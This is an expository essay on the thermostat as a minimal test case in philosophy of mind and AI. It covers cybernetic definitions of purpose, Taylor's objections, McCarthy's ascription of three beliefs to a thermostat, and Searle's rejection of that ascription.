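# The thermostat as a minimal test case for intelligence and belief

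## How a thermostat works and in what sense it has a purpose

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature by switching a heater on and off. For about a century, philosophers, and later researchers in artificial intelligence, have used it to test definitions of purpose, belief, consciousness and intelligence. If a thermostat satisfies a definition, whoever proposed the definition must either accept that a thermostat has that property or add a condition that excludes it. The computer scientist John McCarthy accepted that thermostats have beliefs, and the philosopher David Chalmers took seriously the possibility that they have experiences. The dispute over purpose is the oldest and assumes the least about minds, so this report discusses it before the others.

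### The device

The target value of a controller is its set point, which in this example is 20 °C. The thermostat turns the heater on when the room falls below 19 °C and off when the room rises above 21 °C. Between those two values it leaves the heating as it is, and engineers call this range the dead band. (A degree either way is generous. *Relay Control*, a page of university course notes, gives half a degree to one degree Fahrenheit as typical for home heating.)

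To trace a cycle one also needs a room. Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, supplies a simple one. With the heater off, the temperature x changes at the rate −0.1x, and with the heater on at the rate 5 − 0.1x. That amounts to a house with 0 °C outside and a heater that would bring the room to 50 °C if it ran for ever. Henzinger leaves the unit of time open and allows some slack in when the heater switches. With hours as the unit, and switching at exactly 19 and 21, the equations give this:

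| Minute | Room | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 °C, falling | off |
| 31 | 19 °C | switches on |
| 50 | 20 °C, rising | on |
| 71 | 21 °C | switches off |
| 100 | 20 °C, falling | off |

So the heater runs for 40 minutes in every 100. The room passes through 20 °C at minute 50 and again at minute 100, but the heater is on the first time and off the second, so the temperature alone doesn't determine the output. Inside the dead band, the rule in *Relay Control* keeps the heater's output at its previous value, which requires the device to store something about the past. Lee and Seshia, in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, define a system's state as a summary of everything in the past that affects how the system reacts from now on. Their model thermostat has two states, heating and cooling, which take one bit to store. The thermostat retains nothing else about its history, such as how long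 the heater has been running or how cold last night was. The stored bit prevents chattering, the rapid switching on and off that would occur near 20 °C if the thermostat had only a single threshold there.

A thermostat works by negative feedback, in which a measured departure from the target triggers action that reduces the departure. Cold air switches the heater on, the heater warms the air, and the warm air switches the heater off. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of such machines, illustrates the same principle with the float valve in a toilet tank. Falling water opens the valve, the inflow lifts the float, and the float shuts the valve. If an electrician wired the thermostat backwards, so that warmth turned the heater on, the feedback would be positive and would push the room toward one temperature extreme or the other. A thermostat is a single-loop controller, which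 means it measures one quantity, compares it with one target and acts to reduce the difference. Unlike some controllers, it does not learn or plan.

If a timer that ran the heater for 40 minutes in every 100 replaced the thermostat, nobody in the room could tell the difference as long as it stayed 0 °C outside. If the outdoor temperature then dropped to −10 °C, the timer would keep the same schedule, and the room's average temperature would also fall by ten degrees, to about 10 °C. In the same model, the thermostat would heat for 60 minutes and rest for 40, keeping the room between 19 and 21 °C. The timer doesn't measure anything, so nothing that happens in the room can change what it does.

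That is all there is to the device, which is why it makes such a good test. Arguments about whether a bee has beliefs get tangled up with arguments about the facts, because nobody knows everything that goes on inside a bee. Nothing about the thermostat is hidden. Two people who know the switching rule, the one bit and the physics of the room, and who still disagree about whether the thing has a purpose or a belief, must be disagreeing about what "purpose" or "belief" means. (Consciousness may be an exception, since some philosophers hold that a complete description of a mechanism leaves the question of experience open.)

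Many of the disputed terms name intentional states, which are states that are about something, such as a belief that the room is cold or a desire for warmth. "Intentional" in this sense does not mean "deliberate". Purpose seems easier to define than belief because we might be able to define it from behaviour alone, without first settling whether the thermostat has any intentional states.

### Purpose as negative feedback

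During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. This work led to a short essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, a new field concerned with complex systems. The three wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific concept again. Their model machine is a target-seeking torpedo and they never mention a thermostat, but their definitions apply to one directly.

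They study an object only through its inputs, the outside events that modify it, and its outputs, the changes it produces in its surroundings. They deliberately leave out what the object is made of and how its parts fit together. Behaviour is then any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. They admit that this definition is too broad to be useful, and narrow it in steps.

Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive if it does not, as with a thrown stone or a bird soaring on the wind. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning an end state in which the object reaches "a definite correlation" in time or space with another object or event. Otherwise it is random. Purposeful behaviour divides again according to whether signals from the goal modify the action while it is under way. A snake striking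 at a frog gets no such signals, because the strike is over before a nerve impulse could travel from eye to muscle. A target-seeking torpedo does get them, and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the old word "teleological" for behaviour of this kind. Some teleological behaviour is also predictive. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to. Predictions differ in order according to how many paths must be anticipated, and hitting a moving target with a stone involves two, the target's and the stone's.

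The thermostat belongs in the same class as the amoeba. Its goal is a room at 20 °C, the gap between the reading and the set point governs the heater, and nothing in it extrapolates. However, a thermostat on the wall produces no heat. It controls energy that stays outside it, so under a strict reading of the 1943 definition its behaviour is passive, like a soaring bird's, and only active behaviour can be purposeful. The thermostat and heater taken together are active. Whether the thermostat has a purpose therefore depends on whether the heater is counted as part of it. This is a slight weakness in the definition, though it does little harm if one always includes the heater.

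Rosenblueth and colleagues justify calling this purpose by comparing it with voluntary action. A person who decides to drink from a glass chooses that goal, and the muscle contractions follow without being chosen. In patients with disease of the cerebellum, the hand carrying the glass towards the mouth swings more and more widely until the water spills. A machine with badly damped feedback fails in the same way, overshooting its target and then overcorrecting by more each time. From this likeness they hypothesised that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. Their case for the definition is mostly that it is fruitful. They concede that its phrase "may be interpreted" is vague, but keep the concept because it groups together animals and machines that work and fail in similar ways.

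Not everything has a purpose in this sense. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal, a clock runs regularly but towards no particular final condition, and a gun can be fired at random. The heater's timer is like the clock. Purpose in this sense also does not require the future to act on the past, which was scientists' main objection to teleology. The heater responds to the present gap between the reading and the set point, and the room reaches 20 °C later as a result.

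### Taylor's objections

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked nearly every term in the essay. The October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science carried his comments, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and his rejoinder. Some of his complaints are about wording. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) observed that under the 1943 definition, a motionless object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also noted that the essay never defines "correlation", and took it to mean that two things stand in some mutual relationship. If that is all it means, the definition of a goal excludes very little.

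The counterexamples depend on this looseness. Nahas (2025) reports two in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on the history of the debate. A roulette wheel with an added weight counts as purposeful because it now tends towards a particular resting place. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January also counts as purposeful, because it has reached a final condition that correlates perfectly with an event.

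In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections and maintained that an observer must be able to recognise purpose from the act, without speculating about the structure of whatever is acting. They imagined a car following a man down a road in order to run him over, and asked what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether it is driven by a human being or by sensors and mechanical controls. According to Nahas, they enlarged their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, and so accepted that a weighted roulette wheel and a compass needle behave purposefully.

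Taylor's stopped clock is a counterexample to the broad definition of purposeful behaviour, but not to the narrower class of behaviour under negative feedback, to which the thermostat belongs. The clock's hands stay put if somebody moves them back five minutes, whereas if somebody opens a window in a heated room, the thermostat runs the heater for longer and, unless the draught is too strong, brings the temperature back. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" came close to this point in 1943 when it remarked that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. That remark is hard to reconcile with the paper's own example of a striking snake, whose behaviour it classes as purposeful even though the snake gets no feedback once the strike has begun.

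The compass needle is a harder case, because it swings back to north when pushed. Taylor also paraphrased negative feedback without mentioning a goal, saying that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. An unheated room meets that standard, since it drifts towards the outdoor temperature, more slowly the closer it gets, and returns there after any disturbance. If the thermostat seeks 20 °C by this standard, then on a 0 °C day a room without one apparently seeks 0 °C, and a cooling cup of tea also has a purpose.

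A thermostat seems to differ from an unheated room because it has a separate part that registers the temperature and a dial that anyone can turn without changing the physics of the room. To change the temperature an unheated room tends towards, someone would have to change the weather. But this distinction relies on how the thermostat is built, which the 1943 method was supposed to leave out. A defender of the method could perhaps count turning the dial as another input, so that the difference could still be observed from outside.

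### A goal the room never reaches

If open windows make the room lose heat three times as fast, the heater in Henzinger's equations runs continuously and the temperature levels off at 16.7 °C, never reaching 20 °C. Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal as a final condition the object reaches with respect to some other object or event, and they describe feedback as signals from the goal. In this case there is no such event, and nothing at 20 °C for a signal to come from. The system's final condition is 16.7 °C, and an observer judging only by what happened would have every reason to call that the goal. The same observer could not tell this thermostat from one set to 25 °C, or from a heater with its switch jammed on.

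The problem is older than cybernetics. Nahas finds it in the work of the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who in 1918 discussed an organism hunting for a pin. The organism is not hunting for any particular pin, and it can keep hunting even if there is no pin to find. Perry's solution was to treat the object as hypothetical. The pin is related to the search as an imagined key is to a lock, which the key would fit if it existed.

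The solution for the thermostat is to say that its goal is 20 °C because of what it would do. If the room rose above 21 °C, the heating would stop, and if the room then fell below 19 °C, the heating would start again. Anyone can check this by shutting the windows. Nahas objects that the goal is then no longer an observable feature of the environment, so the observer has to infer some internal propensity from the behaviour. That propensity is hard to identify in an animal hunting for a pin, but in the thermostat it is the position of the dial. The missing goal object therefore only slightly weakens the case that the thermostat has a purpose, but it casts more doubt on the idea that one can establish this without looking inside.

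It also brings purpose closer to the intentional states. A dial set to 20 °C in a room stuck at 16.7 °C looks very much like a state about a temperature the room does not have, just as a desire for warmth in a cold house is about warmth that is missing. McCarthy went on to ascribe a goal to the thermostat as well as beliefs, and other researchers have since tried to measure goal-directedness formally.

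### The device's purpose and the designer's

Rosenblueth and colleagues called the purposeful behaviour of a torpedo intrinsic. They contrasted it with a gun, which people may use for a purpose but whose own operation doesn't involve reaching a goal. Nahas objects to this use of "intrinsic". In the tradition from Aristotle through Kant, a knife's purpose is extrinsic because a maker or user gives it one, while an organism's purposes are intrinsic because they arise from its own activity. By that standard, the purposes of the torpedo and the thermostat are extrinsic. The philosopher Hans Jonas complained that the cyberneticists had confused serving a purpose with carrying one out.

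A thermostat can carry out a purpose without serving anyone's. Its designer may have wanted to sell thermostats, and the householder may want to stop the pipes freezing or keep the fuel bill down, but none of these aims is part of the switching rule. If the thermometer reads three degrees too high, a thermostat set to 20 °C steadily holds the room around 17 °C, and the householder is cold. If the family moves out and forgets to turn the heating off, the thermostat keeps the empty rooms at 20 °C, which benefits nobody. A blanket serves somebody's purpose but regulates nothing. The temperature a thermostat holds is therefore a fact about the device that does not vary with what anyone currently wants from it. Calling this the device's purpose is harmless as long as the phrase is taken to mean nothing more.

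In 1917, Perry discussed the thermostat as a typical case of what he called compensatory adjustment, the tendency to maintain an equilibrium. He allowed that it might be useful to call such adjustment purposive, but he doubted that it was real purpose, because the response restores the balance without occurring for the sake of restoring it. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, he used a stricter definition, under which an action is purposeful when its agreement with the agent's expectation determines it. A thermostat has no expectations in any ordinary sense, so it doesn't meet this definition. Perry looked for genuine purpose in animals that learn by trial and error, where one can say that the animal adopted a particular movement because it worked.

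A thermostat may differ from a mammal mainly in having no stake in its own success. A mammal that stops regulating its temperature dies, while a thermostat's failure matters only to the people in the house. Nahas argues that the machines the cyberneticists built as models of teleology missed this role of homeostasis, the body's regulation of its own internal conditions, in keeping the organism alive. The fact that somebody else chose the thermostat's set point does not fully explain the difference, since no mammal chose its own body temperature.

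This difference gives a clear sense in which the thermostat's purpose is not its own. But someone who defines purpose by error correction can accept this and keep the definition. The torpedo in the 1943 example steers towards the ship even though reaching that goal destroys it.

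## McCarthy's argument that thermostats have beliefs

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that a simple thermostat has three beliefs and a goal. This goes further than defining purpose by error correction, which lets someone credit a thermostat with a purpose without saying whether it believes anything. The thermostat was the first case on which McCarthy tried his rules for when to say that something knows or believes anything. His motive was practical. A programmer needs such rules to write a program that plans trips, because the program has to work out what travel agents and airline reservation computers know.

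### The argument

McCarthy doesn't number his premises, but the argument has roughly these steps:

1. It is legitimate to ascribe a mental quality to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it expresses about a person.
2. We may ascribe mental qualities one at a time, so a machine can have beliefs without having the rest of a mind.
3. We can state criteria for a good assignment of beliefs to a machine's states.
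4. For the thermostat, an assignment exists that meets those criteria well enough.

McCarthy concludes that it is legitimate to say that the thermostat has beliefs, which is a separate question from whether it is useful to say so. Ascribing beliefs to a machine is useful if it helps someone understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He thinks ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know.

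Most of McCarthy's examples of useful belief ascription are computer programs. Someone with a program's complete listing could in principle simulate it without mentioning belief, but McCarthy gave six reasons to mention belief anyway. The program's current state is usually hidden even when the listing is available. The simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and a finite number of simulations may not establish a general statement about what the program does. Beliefs can also be easier to understand than code, closer to what the designer had in mind, and a better way to express how two programs differ. For example, if a time-sharing computer, which is shared by many users, won't run someone's job, he might guess that it believes he has just run or has used up his quota. He can often test these guesses while knowing very little about the code. Few of these reasons apply to a thermostat,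 because it stores a single bit that anyone can check by taking off the cover.

Saying that a thermostat believes the room is too cold expresses only a small part of "the same information" that it would express about a person, and McCarthy doesn't say how much is enough. If Anna believes that the room is too cold, we can expect her to turn up the heating, say so if asked, put on a jumper, and wonder whether somebody left a window open. We can expect the thermostat only to turn up the heating.

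McCarthy would probably reply that we can ascribe mental qualities one at a time. He refused in advance to answer anyone who says that a machine must do something more before we may speak of its mental qualities. That seems fair when the critic demands humour or love. It is less fair to a critic who thinks that a belief consists partly in its connections with other beliefs, since we expect someone who believes that the room is cold to form suspicions like Anna's about the window. McCarthy allows that beliefs and goals may need to be defined together.

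### Two kinds of definition

Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined purpose by inputs and outputs alone. McCarthy thought purely behavioural definitions were awkward for mental qualities, because one quality can block the effects of another. For example, a person may think you are stupid but be too polite to say so. He proposed two other kinds of definition.

A *definition relative to an approximate theory* gives a term a meaning within a theory that is only roughly true, and claims no more precision for the term than the theory has. In McCarthy's example, a quantity u depends on three others, u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. When all three are 1, it is true within the theory that if x were 2, u would be 5, because we can change x and hold y and z fixed. In the real world, whatever raised x might also have changed y. Two ski instructors may disagree about whether a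 student would have stayed upright if he had bent his knees, and then agree after watching a film. McCarthy attributes their agreement to a shared theory of skiing, which lets them settle the question without imagining another possible world in detail.

We can treat the thermostat in the same way. The approximate theory describes it as having a belief about the room and a goal, which we can vary separately. Within that theory, if the thermostat had believed that the room was OK, it would not have called for heat. Several physical differences could have produced that belief, such as a warmer room or a bent sensor. The theory doesn't specify which, and for most purposes it doesn't have to.

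A *second-order structural definition* defines belief in terms of a machine's internal states. For a machine whose workings we know, we can write a belief predicate B(s, p), which is true if the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. McCarthy thought it impossible to write one general predicate that would give the beliefs of every machine in every world. Instead, he proposed a predicate about predicates, β(W, M, B), which is true if B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. B is like a translation of a particular book, and β is like the standards for judging translations.

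The sentences p belong to a language that we choose for our convenience, and the machine need not contain any sentences. McCarthy could therefore discuss the beliefs of dogs and corporations in the same terms as those of thermostats.

McCarthy's argument risks circularity. By a "good" B, he means one whose ascriptions agree with our ideas of what the machine would believe, so someone who thinks a thermostat believes nothing will reject every B that gives it a belief. McCarthy concedes that a second-order definition cannot guarantee that any B will qualify. To persuade such a skeptic, he needs criteria that both sides could accept before they consider the thermostat.

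### Three beliefs and seven criteria

McCarthy's thermostat has a dead band of one degree on either side of the set point. His simplest belief predicate, B, allows it only three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. The thermostat's goal is that the room should be OK. He also describes a slightly richer B, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He says we would need beliefs about the actual temperature to allow for errors in the thermometer.

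He gives seven criteria for a good B. The verdicts in the right-hand column go beyond his own brief comparison.

| Criterion | What it asks for | The thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious consequences | The beliefs include obvious consequences of one another | Fails, or leaves idle if the language has only three sentences |
| Reasonable change | New beliefs come from old ones, from messages or from observation, and do not change too fast | Meets, through observation alone |
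| Consistency | The beliefs are as consistent as possible | Meets |
| Rational action | The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals | Meets in part |
| Communication | The machine's assertions are among its beliefs, unless it has a goal that involves lying | Leaves almost idle, since it only sends commands |
| Introspection | Some machines have beliefs about their own beliefs | Leaves idle |
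| Economy | The beliefs are as few and as stable as the behaviour allows | Meets, with a complication inside the dead band |

"The room is too cold" implies "The room is not too hot", which McCarthy's B leaves out. Adding it makes the ascription less economical, but there are no consequences to include if we choose a language that has only the three sentences and no word for "not". McCarthy says the beliefs are consistent because they are independent of one another. This looks like a slip, since a room cannot be both too cold and too hot. The beliefs are consistent because the thermostat has only one of them at a time.

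A bigger problem is that the thermostat's actions fit its goal but don't follow from the beliefs McCarthy gives it. A thermostat that believes the room is too cold, and has the goal that the room should be OK, has no reason to call for heat unless it also believes that calling for heat will warm the room. None of McCarthy's three sentences expresses that belief. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) allowed the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, including one that it should turn on the boiler if it wants the room warmer.

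McCarthy said that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to thermostats in order to study them, and that he did so "partly as a provocation" to people who regarded such talk as sloppy. The philosopher John Searle attacked the claim that thermostats have beliefs the following year. McCarthy also denied that the thermostat must understand the concept "too cold". The words and grammar of "The room is too cold" belong to our language, and the thermostat has nothing that corresponds to them. It has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

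### Does the thermostat believe that the heat is on?

McCarthy also says that the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on or off. This is harder to accept, because inside the dead band the thermostat's output depends on a stored bit.

In the 100-minute cycle described earlier, the room's temperature only touches the two ends of the dead band. Under McCarthy's ascription, the thermostat therefore holds the beliefs that the room is too cold and that it is too hot for only an instant each per cycle. The rest of the time, including the 40 minutes when the heater is running, it believes the room is OK. Whenever the room passes through 20 °C, the thermostat has the same belief and the same goal, but the heater is on only if the room is warming up. The three beliefs and the goal therefore can't explain why the heater is sometimes on and sometimes off at the same temperature.

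One solution is to place the bit of memory in the furnace instead of the thermostat. McCarthy describes the thermostat as sending the furnace a message when it believes that the room is too cold or too hot. If it sends nothing in between, and the furnace stays on or off according to the last message, the thermostat needs no memory. But if the thermostat calls for heat by holding a switch closed, the bit is in the thermostat, and two different states of the device both count as the belief "The room is OK".

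In that case McCarthy's own criteria favour adding a fourth belief to his three. He wanted to treat changes of internal state as changes of belief as far as was reasonable, and economy is a reason to prefer a smaller set of beliefs only if it explains as much as a larger one. One candidate is "The heat is on", and Dennett's list includes a belief about whether the boiler is on or off. But the thermostat has no input from the furnace, so if the furnace breaks down while the room is warming up, the switch stays closed. A belief that the heat is on would then be false, and no observation of the furnace would have produced it or could correct it. So McCarthy was probably right that the thermostat has no opinion about the heat. A better candidate is "The room has been too cold more recently than it has been too hot", which comes from observation and stays true after the furnace fails.

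This might not have worried McCarthy, who expected a description of people in mental terms to leave some of their behaviour unpredicted. For a thermostat, though, we can predict the remaining behaviour by adding one belief.

### A stuck valve, cut wires and a car

McCarthy gives an example from his own house in which ascribing beliefs to thermostats is of some use. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to each area, and another controlled when the furnace heated the water. One day it was too hot upstairs. Perhaps either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither had made a mistake. A controller had tried to turn off the water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

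The plumber had to come twice. Meanwhile, the household turned the system off, waited for the house to cool, and let both parts warm up together. McCarthy remarks that the system was physically capable of doing this itself but lacked the knowledge or the will. It also did not know that it had failed to turn off the water, because nothing in it registered the failure.

Mental vocabulary lets people sort the possible faults correctly into false beliefs and a failed attempt, and even those who know nothing about heating systems already know how to use it. The benefit is small, since an engineer would have found the fault just as quickly by asking whether a sensor was wrong or a valve was stuck.

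McCarthy then considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He wants to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone fix it. His "excuse" is that we may describe the object as a broken temperature control system and not merely as some parts on a wall.

McCarthy concedes a good deal when he relaxes the condition of rational action for a thermostat with cut wires. Such a thermostat registers the temperature but controls nothing, much like a thermometer. If it has beliefs only because we classify it as a broken thermostat, an identical object built as a thermometer may have none. If the classification doesn't matter, thermometers have beliefs too. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) says that some versions of pure interpretationism might imply that thermometers have beliefs. Pure interpretationism is the view that a system has certain beliefs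 if we can interpret it as having them, with no further conditions. McCarthy does impose further conditions, but rational action is the one most likely to exclude a thermometer.

In a note to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy says that having beliefs is not primarily a matter of complexity. Cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them, and he thinks the same may be true of a computer's basic hardware without its program. He doesn't explain why, but one explanation that fits his criteria is that a car mostly does what its driver makes it do, so we gain little by ascribing goals to it. Many car engines do contain a thermostat, a valve that opens when the coolant gets hot, and by McCarthy's standards we have about as much reason to ascribe beliefs to it as to a room thermostat.

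### Does economy keep stones out and let thermostats in?

McCarthy relies on economy to ensure that we assign no beliefs "to stones that don't change and don't behave". If B2 ascribes everything that B1 does and more, but B1 accounts for all the same state changes and outputs, we should prefer B1. An inert stone has no behaviour to account for, so the best B for it ascribes nothing. By the same rule, the three beliefs are an improvement for the thermostat, because an empty B leaves all its switching unexplained.

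But this only separates things that do something from things that do nothing. A stone warmed by the sun cools in the evening to the temperature of the air. We could say that it believes it is too warm and wants to match the air, which would explain changes that an empty B does not. The economy criterion cannot rule this out, because it compares ascriptions of belief only with one another. If we also compared them with explanations from ordinary physics, we would reject the stone's beliefs. We would also reject the thermostat's, since McCarthy admits that we can understand a thermostat perfectly well without them.

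McCarthy also says that across the class of possible thermostats, the beliefs are more constant than the mechanisms that measure and represent the temperature. One thermostat uses a metal strip that bends as it warms and another uses an electronic sensor, but both can believe that the room is too cold. This helps distinguish thermostats from warm stones, which all cool in much the same way, so describing them in terms of belief doesn't reveal anything they share despite different mechanisms.

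The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter test he called the unity condition. We may explain behaviour by beliefs and wants only if doing so unifies episodes that would otherwise have too little in common. Bennett imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus and one kind of movement cover every case, so we need not mention a desire for food. But if an animal gets food in many ways and in response to many kinds of stimulus, perhaps all those occasions have in common is that the animal could do something to get food.

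Bennett was criticising Dennett, not McCarthy, but he meant his condition to exclude thermostats, and it also weakens McCarthy's appeal to thermostats as a class. Thermostats differ in their internal parts, yet each one turns the heat on at one temperature and off at a higher one. That rule applies to all of them just as constantly as the three beliefs do, and it can be stated without mentioning belief. So economy excludes inert stones on principle, but for thermostats it only determines which beliefs to ascribe if we have already decided to ascribe some. McCarthy could reply that Bennett's condition concerns whether the ascription is useful, and that he has already conceded it isn't very useful. They would then disagree about whether an ascription can be legitimate when it is of so little use.

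### Is the ascription unique?

McCarthy compares finding B to solving a cryptogram, where the solver looks for a cipher that would produce the text from a plausible message. Nobody proves that the solution is unique, but people almost never find two, "except for very short cryptograms". The thermostat is like a very short cryptogram because it has more than one solution. McCarthy gives two and says that it isn't clear which is better, and Dennett's list is a third.

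Under McCarthy's rule, a system believes p if every reasonably good B, or way of ascribing beliefs to it, ascribes p. In a room at 18 °C, his simplest B ascribes "The room is too cold", while the richer one ascribes something like "It is 18 °C" and "It should be 20 °C". The two lists have no sentence in common, so under a literal reading of the rule, the thermostat believes nothing. But if we add the obvious consequences of the richer list, "The room is too cold" appears on both. The thermostat therefore has this belief only if we apply the criterion that B should include obvious consequences, which the simplest B does little to satisfy.

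In a much stranger rival ascription, the thermostat wants the room to be as far from 20 °C as possible and believes that heating a room makes it colder. When the room is too cold, it calls for heat to make it colder still. When the room is too hot, it stops the heat to make it hotter. This fits all the switching, and the thermostat always does what it believes will achieve its goal. The belief about heating is false, but McCarthy doesn't require a good B to ascribe true beliefs. We reject this ascription because we know what heaters do and why people install thermostats, which we can't learn from the switching alone.

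Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we cannot uniquely separate how an agent plans from what it wants if we know only its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. Even a reasonable preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because it cannot distinguish the true explanation from others that would lead to bad results if we acted on them. We also need assumptions that observation alone can't provide, such as McCarthy's requirement that the agent act rationally. This requirement rules out interpreting a thermostat as always acting against its own goal, but not as acting rationally on a false belief about heating.

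Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, turn McCarthy's approach into a formal model of an agent with beliefs, preferences and a decision strategy. They look for versions of the model that fit both the agent's actions and our general background knowledge. They identify a class of "goal-seeking" agents that one can model this way, and propose two criteria for choosing between models that fit. Under certain conditions, these criteria lead to a single choice.

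McCarthy expected the ascription of beliefs to be unique only for systems "of practical interest". He argued that if radically different ascriptions were equally good, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities about our acquaintances' beliefs. This is plausible for acquaintances because we have a great deal of their behaviour to interpret, but a thermostat does so little that its beliefs are less definite.

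### The 1983 article

McCarthy returned to the thermostat in a popular article for Psychology Today. His *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983) give the main idea, which was to make the thermostat more elaborate until it became hard to describe what we know about it without mental terms. (They also suggest a picture of McCarthy dressed as Tom Wolfe in front of an ordinary one.)

In the August draft of *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold. He says the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks. He still allows the thermostat only three possible beliefs, and adds that it does not believe it is a thermostat.

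He then imagines a climate controller that Honeywell might sell in ten or twenty years, which is a much better case for ascribing beliefs than an ordinary wall thermostat. It knows what temperature and humidity each family member prefers, detects who is in the room, and works out a compromise that considers who last had to put up with an uncomfortable room. If the room is uncomfortable, the explanation might be that the controller has confused you with Grandpa, is keeping the room hot in case Grandpa comes in, or has forgotten what you like. A child who could not read the technical appendix could understand these explanations, and McCarthy expects that the designer would have used mental terms in the specification.

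In the article, McCarthy also changes the standard. He approves of ascribing human characteristics to a machine when this says something we could not say as conveniently in another way, rather than asking whether the ascription expresses the same information as it does about a person. When we say that a dog wants to go out, this "corresponds in an informative way with similar statements about people", which is easier to satisfy than sameness. The test of convenience is harder for a thermostat to meet, and McCarthy admits that if we had only thermostats to think about, we would not bother with the concept of belief at all.

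McCarthy's new reason for including thermostats is an analogy with numbers. In his draft of May 1983, he points out that we would not bother with the concept of number either if we only thought about sets with one member. But we understand the number system best if we include one and even zero. In a theory of the mental qualities of machines, the thermostat is like the number one, and a stone is like zero. The analogy shows why a theory of belief could reasonably include thermostats, but not that it has to. Arithmetic is awkward without zero and one, but McCarthy doesn't show that a theory of belief would be worse if it started with the climate controller.

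By December 1983, McCarthy had gone further, writing in the draft *Ascriptionism* that things have mental properties only in the sense that we can usefully ascribe them. In 1979 he had defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats on the grounds that an ascription could be legitimate without being very useful, a distinction the draft abandons. He also advised researchers to study belief in central cases, where almost everyone agrees, and to stop looking for the limits of the concept. His example is a child who says that Fido thinks the bone is in his left hand.

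## Whether ascribed beliefs are real: Searle against McCarthy and Dennett

The philosopher John Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named the three from his 1979 paper, with "just right" in place of "OK". Searle told the story in a book passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, and added that he admired McCarthy's courage. He did not mind that people find it natural to talk about thermostats this way, but he objected to taking the talk literally, which put him at odds with both McCarthy and Dennett.

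### Searle's argument from the thermostat

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, was attacking what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and that its program explains how human minds work. He quoted McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and argued against it from two premises:

1. A science of the mind must be able to tell systems that have minds from systems that don't, and the difference must lie in the systems themselves and not in the eye of the beholder.
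2. Humans have beliefs, while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't.

Searle concludes that any theory on which thermostats have beliefs is false, because the thermostat is a counterexample to it. He argues that whether something has a mind must depend on the thing itself, since otherwise people could treat hurricanes as having minds, and one another as having none, whenever they liked. He adds that if the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the sense in which our spouses and children do, then so do most of the other machines in the room. Strong AI then could not explain what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver.

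That last step is weak. McCarthy said that having beliefs seems to be a characteristic of most machines capable of solving problems. Searle extends this to most of the machines in the room, including the light switch, which doesn't solve any problems. And a theory that gives a thermostat three beliefs and a person millions can still distinguish between them, just as a theory of heat can distinguish an ice cube from a furnace although both have a temperature. So Searle's case depends almost entirely on the second premise, which he says he is asserting without argument.

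Searle asks his readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for the thermostat to have real beliefs. Real beliefs have a content, conditions under which they are true, and a direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is supposed to make the world match it. Beliefs can also be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. The thermostat does better on direction of fit than Searle allows. An engineer adjusts the sensor if its reading doesn't match the room's temperature, but the heater changes the room if its temperature doesn't match the dial setting. Nothing in the thermostat corresponds to strength of belief, since it turns on the heat in exactly the same way at 18 °C and at 5 °C. It certainly can't be nervous or superstitious, but a dog probably can't be dogmatic either, and Searle finds it completely natural to ascribe intentional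 states to dogs.

### Original and as-if intentionality

Searle also explains why people talk as if machines had beliefs. We say that a door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell, or that a thermostat perceives changes in the temperature. He thinks this comes naturally because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we metaphorically extend our own intentionality to them.

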